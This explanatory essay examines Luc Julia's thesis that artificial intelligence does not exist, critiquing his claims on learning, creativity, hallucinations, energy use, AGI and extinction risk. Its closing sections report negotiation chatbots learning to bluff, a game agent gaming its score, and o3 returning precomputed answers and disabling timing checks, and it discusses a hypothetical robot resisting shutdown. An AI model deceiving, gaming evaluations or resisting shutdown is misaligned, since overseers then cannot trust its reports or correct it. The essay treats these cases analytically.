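# Luc Julia's argument that artificial intelligence does not exist

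## Who is Luc Julia, and what does he mean by saying that AI does not exist?

Luc Julia is a French-American computer scientist who helped develop the voice assistant Siri and later held senior posts at Samsung and Renault. In January 2019 he published the book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"), and he has since defended that claim in further books, in interviews and before the French Senate. He accepts that the software exists but argues that computers have no intelligence and that the name has misled people since the 1950s. He thinks "AI" should stand for "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that extend human abilities in specific tasks while people keep control.

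### Career

Julia comes from Toulouse and took his doctorate in Paris. In 1994 he joined SRI International, a research institute in California, and created its Computer Human Interaction Center, according to Renault Group's *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in Artificial Intelligence, joins Groupe Renault* (2021). He and a colleague, Adam Cheyer, worked there on a voice assistant for finding information on the early web, and in 1997 they filed patents for what later became Siri. Julia then founded start-ups including BravoBrava!, Soliloquy Learning and Orb Networks, according to Thinkers50, a British ranking of management thinkers.

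Julia took no part in the company Siri when Cheyer founded it in 2007, he told Welcome to the Jungle in *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020). He became chief technologist at Hewlett-Packard in 2010, the year Apple bought Siri, and moved to Apple in 2011 at Cheyer's request. Critics dispute how much of Siri is his work. By his own account, the start-up had about 150,000 users, and he had to build servers from scratch for the 300 million Apple was planning for. He stayed about a year, according to the French AI news site ActuIA, then worked at Samsung from 2012 to early 2021, where he opened an AI laboratory in Paris.

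Renault appointed Julia chief scientific officer in April 2021. Sources differ on whether he still holds the post. Thinkers50 still lists him in it, while the publisher's page for his book *The AI Illusion* (2026) describes him as holding it in the blurb but as having left in the author note. He certainly held it in autumn 2025, when he gave the interview in Capgemini Research Institute's *Rewiring today's factories to code tomorrow's cars* (2025). The best evidence that he has left is La Lettre's *Comment François Provost efface l'héritage IA de Luc Julia chez Renault* (2026), a news report of October 9. It places his departure, amid disagreement, ten months before Renault removed the post from its organisation chart. He therefore left around December 2025, under a new chief executive who did not share his predecessor's liking for him.

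### How a program learns: dogs, snakes and a crocodile

Most of what people now call AI comes from machine learning, which builds a program by adjusting its parameters on examples instead of having people write every rule by hand. In *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, the English version of the 2019 book, Julia and Khayat explain machine learning through the perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. Suppose a machine has one sensor that counts paws and another that detects scales. People show it dogs and snakes along with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts the weight given to each sensor until the machine's outputs match those answers. They then show it a crocodile, which has both paws and scales, a combination that wasn't in the examples.

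Suppose training settles on a weight of +1 for each paw and −4 for scales. A dog then scores 4 and a snake scores −4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of "dog", which is 98% for the dog and 2% for the snake. The crocodile has four paws and scales, so its score is 0 and its probability is 50%, roughly the figure Julia gives. If training had settled on +2 for each paw instead, the model would still classify dogs and snakes correctly, but it would classify the crocodile as a dog with 98% confidence.

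Julia concludes that such machines only parrot what people have taught them. But the machine in this example can only count paws and detect scales, and it can only answer "dog" or "snake". A zoologist with the same limits would do no better with a crocodile. The example shows how a classifier works and where a very small one fails, but not what happens when the classifier is a billion times larger.

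A neural network joins many such units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Training adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Julia attributes its rise to the large amount of data on the internet and to graphics chips, which do thousands of small calculations at once. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Instead of "dog" and "snake", it has tens of thousands of possible answers, one for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The right answer is the one that actually follows in the training text. ChatGPT, which made these models famous, appeared almost four years after Julia's book.

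### The argument of the 2019 book

Julia's argument begins with the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy and his fellow organisers used for the subject of a summer workshop they proposed holding at Dartmouth College in 1956. They started from what they called a conjecture, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped ten men could make a significant advance in two months. The workshop fell far short of this, and Julia and Khayat call the word "intelligence" a sham, "based on what one wishes computers could do".

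Julia then goes through the machines that have impressed people. The chess-playing Turk that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in the 1770s had a man hidden in the cabinet. IBM's Watson, which beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had an enormous memory and could process 500 gigabytes of data a second. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, began posting racist remarks on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Julia suspects the training data was the cause and holds the designers responsible. He says programs carry out the tasks people gave them, invent nothing new, and are "no more than what we, human programmers, have decided they should be".

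Julia writes that a machine needs something like 100,000 pictures of cats to recognise one with 95% accuracy, while a child needs two and will know a cat for life. If the training pictures include no cats at night, the machine will almost certainly fail to recognise one at night. He takes this as proof that programs and brains use very different methods, with programs relying on brute force and brains on innate intelligence.

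This leads Julia to the idea of augmented intelligence, in which machines help with repetitive, easily codified tasks and people keep the control, empathy and common sense. He dismisses fears that machines will wipe out humanity. Funding for AI had already collapsed twice, in the early 1970s and the late 1980s, after promises that nobody could keep. Julia also feared that alarmists and enthusiasts would together cause a third "AI winter", but it has not come.

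### A word and a capability

Julia conflates two claims. The first is that "intelligence" is a poor name for what computers do. The second is that computers cannot invent, cope with the unfamiliar, or learn from a handful of cases. The name we choose doesn't determine what computers can do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess whether or not we call it a very large calculator. Someone could dislike the term and still expect computers to outdo every living scientist.

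Julia's complaint about the name has some merit, since it invites people to imagine a mind. But fields are often named after what they are looking for. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne Université, calls AI an old scientific field in the Assemblée nationale's record of a session of parliament's science office, and in that sense AI clearly exists. Julia also talks about AI as something that exists. He told Politique Internationale that it came out of some seventy years of evolution, and that carmakers had been doing a bit of it without knowing. In his 2019 book he writes that "all the services that are available today can be considered intelligent", which seems inconsistent with its title.

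In the summary of the English edition, Julia and Khayat remark that Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, thought intelligence far too difficult to define. If he was right, showing that machines lack intelligence is as hard as showing that they have it. In practice, Julia looks at how a machine succeeded and concludes that its method was not intelligent. He discounts Watson's win, for example, because it depended on memory and calculation. No machine could meet that standard, because every machine works by some method that could be discounted in the same way.

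His statement that programs are only what programmers decided is similarly loose. It is close to true of hand-written rules, but in machine learning people choose the data, the objective and the training procedure, and the procedure finds the weights. Julia strongly disagrees with those who say that nobody can explain the decisions of deep networks. He gives the example of a refused loan, where one can work out the smallest change in income or debt that would have led to approval. This is useful to the applicant, but it does not explain what the network's millions of weights compute together. The research field of interpretability exists because the people who build these networks do not know.

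So the claim about capability has to rest on the examples.

### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. Julia and Khayat attribute its victory to memory. They write that it held thousands of complete games, along with the paths to victory for each configuration, and found the right move in that data. They call this both "big data" and brute force.

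"Brute force" is a fair description of Deep Blue, but "big data" isn't. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, described it in *Deep Blue* (2002). It had a library of openings, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to guide its early moves, and tables for endings with few pieces left, but for most of a game it searched. It tried its own possible moves, then Kasparov's replies, then its replies to those, examining 100 to 200 million positions a second. It scored the position at the end of each line on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and worked backwards to the move that left it best off against the strongest reply.

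The idea that Deep Blue won by memory is inconsistent with Julia's own figures. He puts the possibilities in chess at between 10^43 and 10^50, and no computer could store a path to victory for each. He partly concedes this when he adds that the machine could anticipate more moves than Kasparov. Anticipating moves means working them out, which is a different ability from looking them up. Deep Blue found good moves in positions that nobody had ever played. Whether that counts as reasoning again depends on how the word is defined. Julia is right that Deep Blue used no machine learning and that its skill was limited to chess.

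Julia is more accurate about AlphaGo, the program built by DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go has far too many possible games for a program to search them all. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves from 160,000 games and then improved it by having copies play each other, and Julia reports both steps. Yet a few pages later he lists AlphaGo among the systems that invent nothing and only follow the rules and examples people feed them. Self-play is already hard to reconcile with that claim, because no human had supplied the games the copies played.

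DeepMind then stopped using human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random play. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search used these to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and the game's actual winner, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It had discovered standard opening sequences that people took centuries to work out, as well as new ones.

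All this was public fifteen months before Julia's book, but his account of AlphaGo leaves it out. One can still say that people decided what AlphaGo Zero should be, since they gave it the rules and set winning as the goal, but they did not give it a single move. "Programs do only what we train them to do" is therefore true of a program's goals, at least for this kind of system, but not of what the program can come up with.

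### Two cats or 100,000

Julia cites no study for his claim that a child needs only two pictures, though anyone who has spent time with a toddler will find it believable. His contrast was roughly fair for the image classifiers of the 2010s. Developers trained them on huge sets of labelled photographs, and the classifiers still made mistakes when objects were shown from unusual angles.

It was never a law, however. In *Human-level Concept Learning through Probabilistic Program Induction*, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum (2015) described a program that worked in the tiny domain of handwritten characters and learned an unfamiliar one from a single example. It treated each character as a sequence of pen strokes. When picking out the same character from a set of twenty, the program was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people.

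Large models brought a broader change. In *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that their model GPT-3 could do many new tasks after being given a few worked examples in the request, without any change to its weights. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did something similar for pictures with CLIP, which they trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. On a standard test collection, CLIP was given only the names of the categories, yet it matched an older network that had trained on the collection's 1.28 million labelled photographs. It was also far more accurate than that network on sketches and other unusual renderings, which are a version of the cat-at-night problem. By 2026 people routinely give a model two or three examples and expect it to continue, so machines can learn from few examples.

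A defender of Julia could reasonably point to the 400 million images, since these models learn quickly from a few examples because they have already trained on a great many. A child has also had a couple of years of nearly continuous visual input before seeing a picture book, so two pictures against 100,000 was never a like-for-like comparison. People still need far less data when everything is counted. Researchers who study this gap estimate that a 13-year-old has met fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on over 15 trillion words and pieces of words, at least 150,000 times as many. Julia was right that machines need far more data and that their methods differ from ours, but learning less efficiently does not mean that they fail to acquire the abilities.

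### Reception, and a neighbouring thesis

The agency that handles the foreign rights to Julia's 2019 book reports sales of over 10,000 copies in France, and an English edition followed in January 2020. ActuIA reviewed the book favorably shortly after publication. It liked the contrast between "Hollywood" AI and the real kind, and thought that even specialists would enjoy the story of Siri. In *لا وجود للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a review for a Beirut journal, Hobeika Haddad (2024) praised the book's simple style as suitable for all kinds of readers and noted how much of the book is personal experience.

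Julia has since extended the thesis to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. In the subtitle of *IA génératives, pas créatives* (2025), he says that artificial intelligence "(still)" does not exist. El Khoury (2026) reviews *The AI Illusion* for language teachers in *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion* and summarizes Julia's current position, which is that these tools only recombine existing data and do not create, understand or reason. This version of the thesis is about what machines can do and hardly depends on the name "artificial intelligence". El Khoury recommends the book as a corrective to hype, whether or not readers accept all its conclusions.

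The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also argue that AI does not exist, but for a different reason. Lamoureux (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, a review that shares Julia's title, summarises their book *The AI Con* (2025) as arguing that the term serves to create hype around a set of algorithmic techniques and attract venture capital. Julia, by contrast, thinks researchers named the field after their hopes. Bender and Hanna prefer to describe generative AI as a machine that extrudes text as a factory extrudes plastic, with no intention behind it. Julia compares AI to the steam engine and electricity and expects it to bring better transport, better healthcare and more interesting work, while Bender and Hanna place it in a long line of machines that employers have brought in to raise output and cut the cost of labour.

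## Is he right that generative AI is neither creative nor reliable?

Julia made his case against generative AI in *IA génératives, pas créatives* (Cherche Midi, 2025), and presented it to English readers in March 2026 in *The AI Illusion: Why Machines Aren't Creative*. In the English book, he attacks seven myths about AI and argues mainly that generative AI creates nothing, produces unreliable output, and uses far too much energy.

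### Recombination

Julia uses "recombination" to mean that a system like ChatGPT finds statistical patterns in a huge stock of human writing and pictures and combines them in response to a prompt, as El Khoury explains. In a talk at a Paris school in December 2025, Julia said that AI generates but the person who writes the prompt does the creating, according to the school's notes, Franklin Paris' *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025). He also cited lawsuits by the New York Times and Getty Images as a sign of how close the output can come to the originals.

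Generative models do sometimes copy their training data, but rarely. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which are the ones it is most likely to have memorised. They generated 500 images from each caption and found near copies of 109 of the originals. Most output is "recombination" only in a looser sense that also applies to human work.

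Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, offered a more careful scheme in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and described three ways of reaching one:

- **Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
- **Exploring** works within an existing style or set of rules and finds possibilities that nobody had noticed. Most professional art and science is of this kind.
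- **Transforming** changes one of the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and got new geometries.

Recombining existing material is one way to be creative, so Julia would need to show that machines' combinations are never new, surprising or valuable. Some evidence suggests that they tend to be similar to one another. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had people write very short stories, some with plot ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. This supports the complaint that AI output is bland, which is much weaker than the claim that machines create nothing.

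### New mathematics

Mathematics makes for a cleaner test than stories, because a proof is either correct or not and specialists know what existed before it.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this required arrangements with more than n^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε above zero and arbitrarily large n. An internal OpenAI model found them in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

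This is exploring in Boden's sense. The rules were simple and public, specialists had worked within them for 80 years, and the model found something they had missed. It could not have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found one.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, concerns a puzzle in which every country on a map must get one of k colours, and every border has a rule under which the colour on one side fixes the colour on the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by choosing a colour for one country, following the rules outwards, and trying another colour if that fails. Khot conjectured that when a few rules have to be broken and there are enough colours, even telling a map on which nearly all the rules can hold from one on which hardly any can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems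 for which nobody knows a fast method. If he is right, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is also NP-hard for many practical optimisation problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of a conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

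Whether the proof counts as transforming is debatable. It obeys the ordinary rules of mathematics, so a strict reader would call it exploring. But Boden was talking about ways of thinking, and the proof's construction, which was unlike any that specialists had used, changes what they can try next. Julia's claim fails on either reading. Every proof recombines known definitions and logical steps, including the ones that win Fields Medals, so describing this proof as a recombination doesn't show that it isn't creative.

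Crediting the prompt does not help either. Khot did create something when he posed the conjecture, but the question was then public for 24 years without an answer. Credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem goes to Andrew Wiles, not to Fermat.

In fairness to Julia, both of his books came out before these results. The publisher also describes *The AI Illusion* as covering what the technology can do "as of today", though the book's title doesn't include that qualification.

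### If creating requires a creator

Another version of the claim can't be settled by a theorem. In *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo compares language models with hurricanes. Both produce order that nobody designed, a storm in one case and a network of correlations between signs in the other. Longo argues that this differs irreducibly from the way evolution and people produce novelty. Julia similarly distinguishes modelling a language from understanding it. In El Khoury's summary, he holds that language models don't understand how words refer to the world or what a writer means to communicate.

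If creating requires someone who means something by the result, then perhaps the Unique Games proof is a discovery that nobody made. Boden herself treated whether a computer could "really" be creative as a philosophical question, separate from whether its results could look creative. This view of creativity is a serious one, and current evidence doesn't refute it, but it can't be used to predict what machines will produce. A reader who concludes from Julia's book that AI won't come up with a new proof, drug or design is mistaken.

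"Understanding" likewise has two senses. Whatever produced the proof had to keep track of what its definitions implied over a long chain of reasoning, which is much of what a teacher checks for when asking whether a student has understood. Whether it also involved any experience is a separate question that nobody knows how to answer.

### Why models make things up

Julia's argument is stronger on hallucinations. In a passage that El Khoury quotes, he writes that "saying 'I don't know' loses points!" The model therefore produces something plausible instead.

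OpenAI researchers make much the same argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and colleagues (2025). Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. If each error instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to abstain. With that penalty, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that almost all gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

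OpenAI published an example alongside the paper. On a set of hard factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks the older model first. If each error subtracts a point, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

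Besides the effect of scoring, Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. No pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, so a model can only memorise it. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Julia goes too far when he adds that a model "lacks an internal mechanism to distinguish true from false statements". For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to estimate the probability that their answers were correct. On many tests the estimates were quite accurate, and larger models did better. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced part of the mechanism in one model. A circuit for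 declining to answer was on by default, and features that respond to familiar names switched it off. Hallucinations could occur when a name was familiar enough to switch off the circuit but the model knew little else about the person. The mechanism is crude and misfires, but without something like it, GPT-5-thinking-mini could hardly have abstained on half the questions while losing only two points of accuracy.

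### How often are they wrong?

Julia told his audience at the school that ChatGPT was wrong 40% of the time in September 2025 (corrected from "2005" in the notes). An audit published that month by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, contains the same figure. NewsGuard took ten false claims circulating in the news and put each to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to spread the claim. ChatGPT repeated the false claim in 12 of its 30 answers, or 40%. If this is Julia's source, he presented the result of a test of resistance to propaganda as a general error rate.

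Tests closer to ordinary use give lower error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic and with web search switched on, about 21% of answers from the older GPT-4o contained at least one major factual error, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 5% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Error rates are higher for news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists graded some 3,000 answers from four assistants and found a significant problem in 45%, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. No single number describes how reliable these systems are, but even a 5% error rate is too high for anyone who files the output unchecked, like the lawyer in one of Julia's stories.

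His remedy is specialisation. According to Franklin Paris, he says a system can reach 99% accuracy if people fine-tune it on trusted data or have it look up trusted documents before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani, Matthew Dahl and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that use the second method, searching curated databases of law, and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The tools did better than GPT-4 on its own but fell far short of 99% accuracy.

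Julia also said that errors are increasing because AI systems are now trained on text that other AI systems wrote. Such training can, in principle, make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of models on the output of the previous one, and the results degraded into nonsense. But developers filter their data and still include human text, and OpenAI's figures show that errors decreased.

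### Energy and water

Julia was worried about energy use before he was worried about generative AI. In 2020 he complained to Welcome to the Jungle that developers could throw data at processors, fail and try again without noticing how much energy they were using, because the machines were out of sight in data centres. The description of his *The AI Illusion* includes the phrase "environmental disaster".

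His figures for single requests are mostly too high. He told the school that 10 to 30 ChatGPT requests use 1.5 litres of water, which is 50 to 150 millilitres each. The nearest published estimate is in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, where Pengfei Li, Jianyi Yang, Mohammad Islam and colleagues (2023) put GPT-3 at half a litre for 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Companies have since released figures of their own:

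| Source | What it covers | Water | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia, December 2025 | One ChatGPT request | 50–150 ml | – |
| Google, August 2025 | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.26 ml | 0.24 Wh |
| OpenAI's Sam Altman, June 2025 | Average ChatGPT query | about 0.3 ml | 0.34 Wh |
| Mistral, July 2025 | A page-long answer, life-cycle analysis | 45 ml | – |

Julia's range is roughly 200 to 600 times Google's figure. Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Google includes the water that cools its data centres but not the water that power stations use. The French company Mistral did a full life-cycle analysis and got a figure close to the bottom of Julia's range. So on the broadest accounting, only his lower figure is defensible.

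He also said that a general-purpose generative system uses 10 to 1,000 times the resources of a Google search. Google estimated in 2009 that a search used 0.3 watt-hours, slightly more than its median Gemini prompt used in 2025. A search today may well use less than it did then, but a factor of 1,000 is implausible for an ordinary text question. Long reasoning, video and agents that work for hours use far more than the median prompt.

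Julia's concern holds up better for total demand. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to more than double by 2030, with AI as the main driver. That increase is on the scale of a large country's demand. OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, which at Altman's figure comes to 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of the data-centre total, so a person who gives up ChatGPT to save energy will save almost none.

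### The Senate hearing and the dispute over Siri

On 18 June 2025 Julia appeared before the economic affairs committee of the French Senate, which broadcast the session live. The official notice, the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), described him as the "concepteur" (designer) of Siri, a specialist in AI and Renault's scientific director. Thibaut Giraud, who makes philosophy videos on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, then published a long attack on the hearing. He accused Julia of inflating his CV and of being wrong about how language models work.

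SRI traces Siri to CALO, a project it led for the US defence research agency DARPA, and to work at the Swiss university EPFL. SRI then spun off a company, which raised $24 million before Apple bought it. Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri*, a profile of its former student Adam Cheyer, credits Cheyer with the first prototype, around 1993, and dates the defence funding to 2003. Julia arrived at SRI in 1994 and decided in 1999 to leave for start-ups, so he was not there for the defence project or the company.

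Julia's own account to Welcome to the Jungle largely agrees with this. He claims a share in the 1997 assistant and the later work at Apple, but not in the company. Calling him "co-creator" is generous but defensible if the 1997 assistant counts as Siri's ancestor, while calling him "designer" without naming anyone else is not defensible. *Luc Julia*, a podcast page from the investment firm Daphni, even calls him "co-founder of Siri", which his own account contradicts.

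Giraud's other charge, about the models, has more bearing on whether Julia is right. Critics say Julia cites an accuracy of about 64% for ChatGPT. This figure almost certainly comes from *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (2023), by Yejin Bang, Samuel Cahyawijaya, Nayeon Lee and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The first version, from February 2023, reports that ChatGPT was 64.33% accurate on average across ten categories of reasoning, and a later version revised this to 63.41%. The researchers tested the chatbot within months of its launch, on small samples of problems in areas such as deduction, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. The figure measures accuracy on those problems, not the share of ChatGPT's statements that are true. OpenAI had also replaced the model several times by the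 time of the hearing.

In August 2025, the newspaper Libération judged the criticisms partly exaggerated. That seems fair for the criticisms about Siri, since Julia did work on an early ancestor and run the product at Apple. The judgment is harder to defend for the 64% figure, which a senator could easily have taken to mean that ChatGPT gets a third of everything wrong.

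## Why does he dismiss AGI and extinction risk, and what rules does he want?

Julia thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match people across most intellectual tasks, is out of reach and that machines will not take over. He thinks the danger comes from people, and he wants rules aimed at them. Researchers have not agreed on what would qualify as AGI, as Bergmann and Downie note in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), an explainer for IBM. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what follows. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more capable successor, which could then do the same.

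### Impossible with present methods, or with any

In *The AI Illusion*, Julia argues that present methods cannot produce AGI. More data and more processing would only turn today's systems into bigger and better "pattern finders", in El Khoury's summary. Julia made a stronger claim on AI Business's podcast in 2023, saying that no method could produce AGI, including quantum computing.

The moderate claim has some support. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power to train it. The error was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. If developers had only enlarged their models since 2020, Julia's forecast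 might look accurate.

But they also changed the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model tried mathematics and programming problems many times, software checked its answers, and training made the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. At this stage nobody showed the model worked solutions. Its score on a hard American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. "Pattern finder" describes such a system poorly, because some of the patterns come from its own successful attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero's came from its own games.

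AI has since progressed faster than almost everyone expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. If present methods were close to their limit, forecasters should have overestimated progress instead. This doesn't prove that AGI is coming, since even fast progress can stop before reaching it.

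Some academics think AGI is already here. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticises a commentary in *Nature* that reaches this conclusion by judging machines by the standard we use for people, rather than by perfection. Julia can reject that conclusion too, because he has said that the artificial intelligence that doesn't exist is "the one that works like ours". On that definition, he could remain right whatever machines learn to do. According to a podcast summary by 31C (2026), he also still describes AI as many narrow tools, each better than us at one thing, and compares it to a calculator. But "narrow" no longer fits, because one model can now write software, translate a contract and prove a theorem.

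Julia's reasons for the absolute claim are closer to philosophy. In London Speaker Bureau's *Exclusive Interview with Luc Julia, co-creator of the Apple voice assistant SIRI*, he gives Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as his favourite quotation and adds that AI doesn't exist because it doesn't think. Landgrebe and Smith argue more rigorously in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, that nobody can model a system that complex well enough to run it on a computer, and that a machine equal to us is therefore impossible. Their conclusion follows only if a machine has to copy the brain to match its results, and AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person without modelling a Go player.

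Julia has a stronger case about quantum computers. They can solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer could calculate the same things given enough time and memory. Nobody has shown that thought is beyond computation, but if it is, quantum computers won't produce it either.

### The Golem, the "charlatans" and the letters of 2023

The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi (2026) write that AGI may never arrive, but that other new forms of AI still could. Julia tends to treat whether AGI will arrive and whether AI could be dangerous as one question. Their point separates the two, because a system could be dangerous without matching people at everything.

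His case against extinction risk goes back to the 2019 book. Julia and Khayat trace the fear to the legend of the Golem, an artificial man whose maker loses control of him, and to stories such as *Frankenstein*. They write that the idea that robots will wipe us out "is not based on tangible facts", though it can make an entertaining film. They argue that a robot with a specific task "cannot create another task on its own", and that the real danger comes from people, since anyone could decide to program killer robots. In the abstract of a talk with the same title as the book, Julia blames "a few charlatans" for making people believe that machines could take power.

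In 2023 some of the field's best-known researchers publicly took the opposite view. In March the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec AI institute Mila (Mila, 2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk (AAP, 2023). In May Bengio also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

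Julia's arguments from 2019 apply to both texts, but "charlatans" is the wrong word for these people. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Bengio and Hinton shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. One can reject a pause without sharing Julia's view of the danger. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, was closer to Julia. He called the pause "not plausibly implementable" and the debate about extinction an absurd use of time.

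### Competence without malice

Most people who worry about extinction don't expect machines to become human or hate us. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, drew a different lesson from the old stories. Magic is dangerous in them because it grants what people ask for, which may not be what they want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell developed this into the argument that a machine can do great harm if it is competent and its goal leaves out something people care about. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Money and computing power would also help a machine pursue almost any goal.

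The strongest reply to Julia's remark about tasks is that a machine can keep the goal it was given and still find steps towards it that its designers never considered. One of his own examples illustrates this. In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had stopped an experiment because two negotiating chatbots had invented a language and become uncontrollable. Julia rightly calls this story a legend. But *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper by Mike Lewis and colleagues on the research, reports that the bots had learned to feign interest in items they did not value, so that they could later give them up as a "compromise". Nobody had programmed them to deceive. They learned to bluff because training rewarded good deals and bluffing helped to secure them.

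Other tangible facts of this kind, all small, predate Julia's book. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The boat circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players. Later systems have exploited their scoring in more sophisticated ways. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. Instead, the model found the answer the grading software had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

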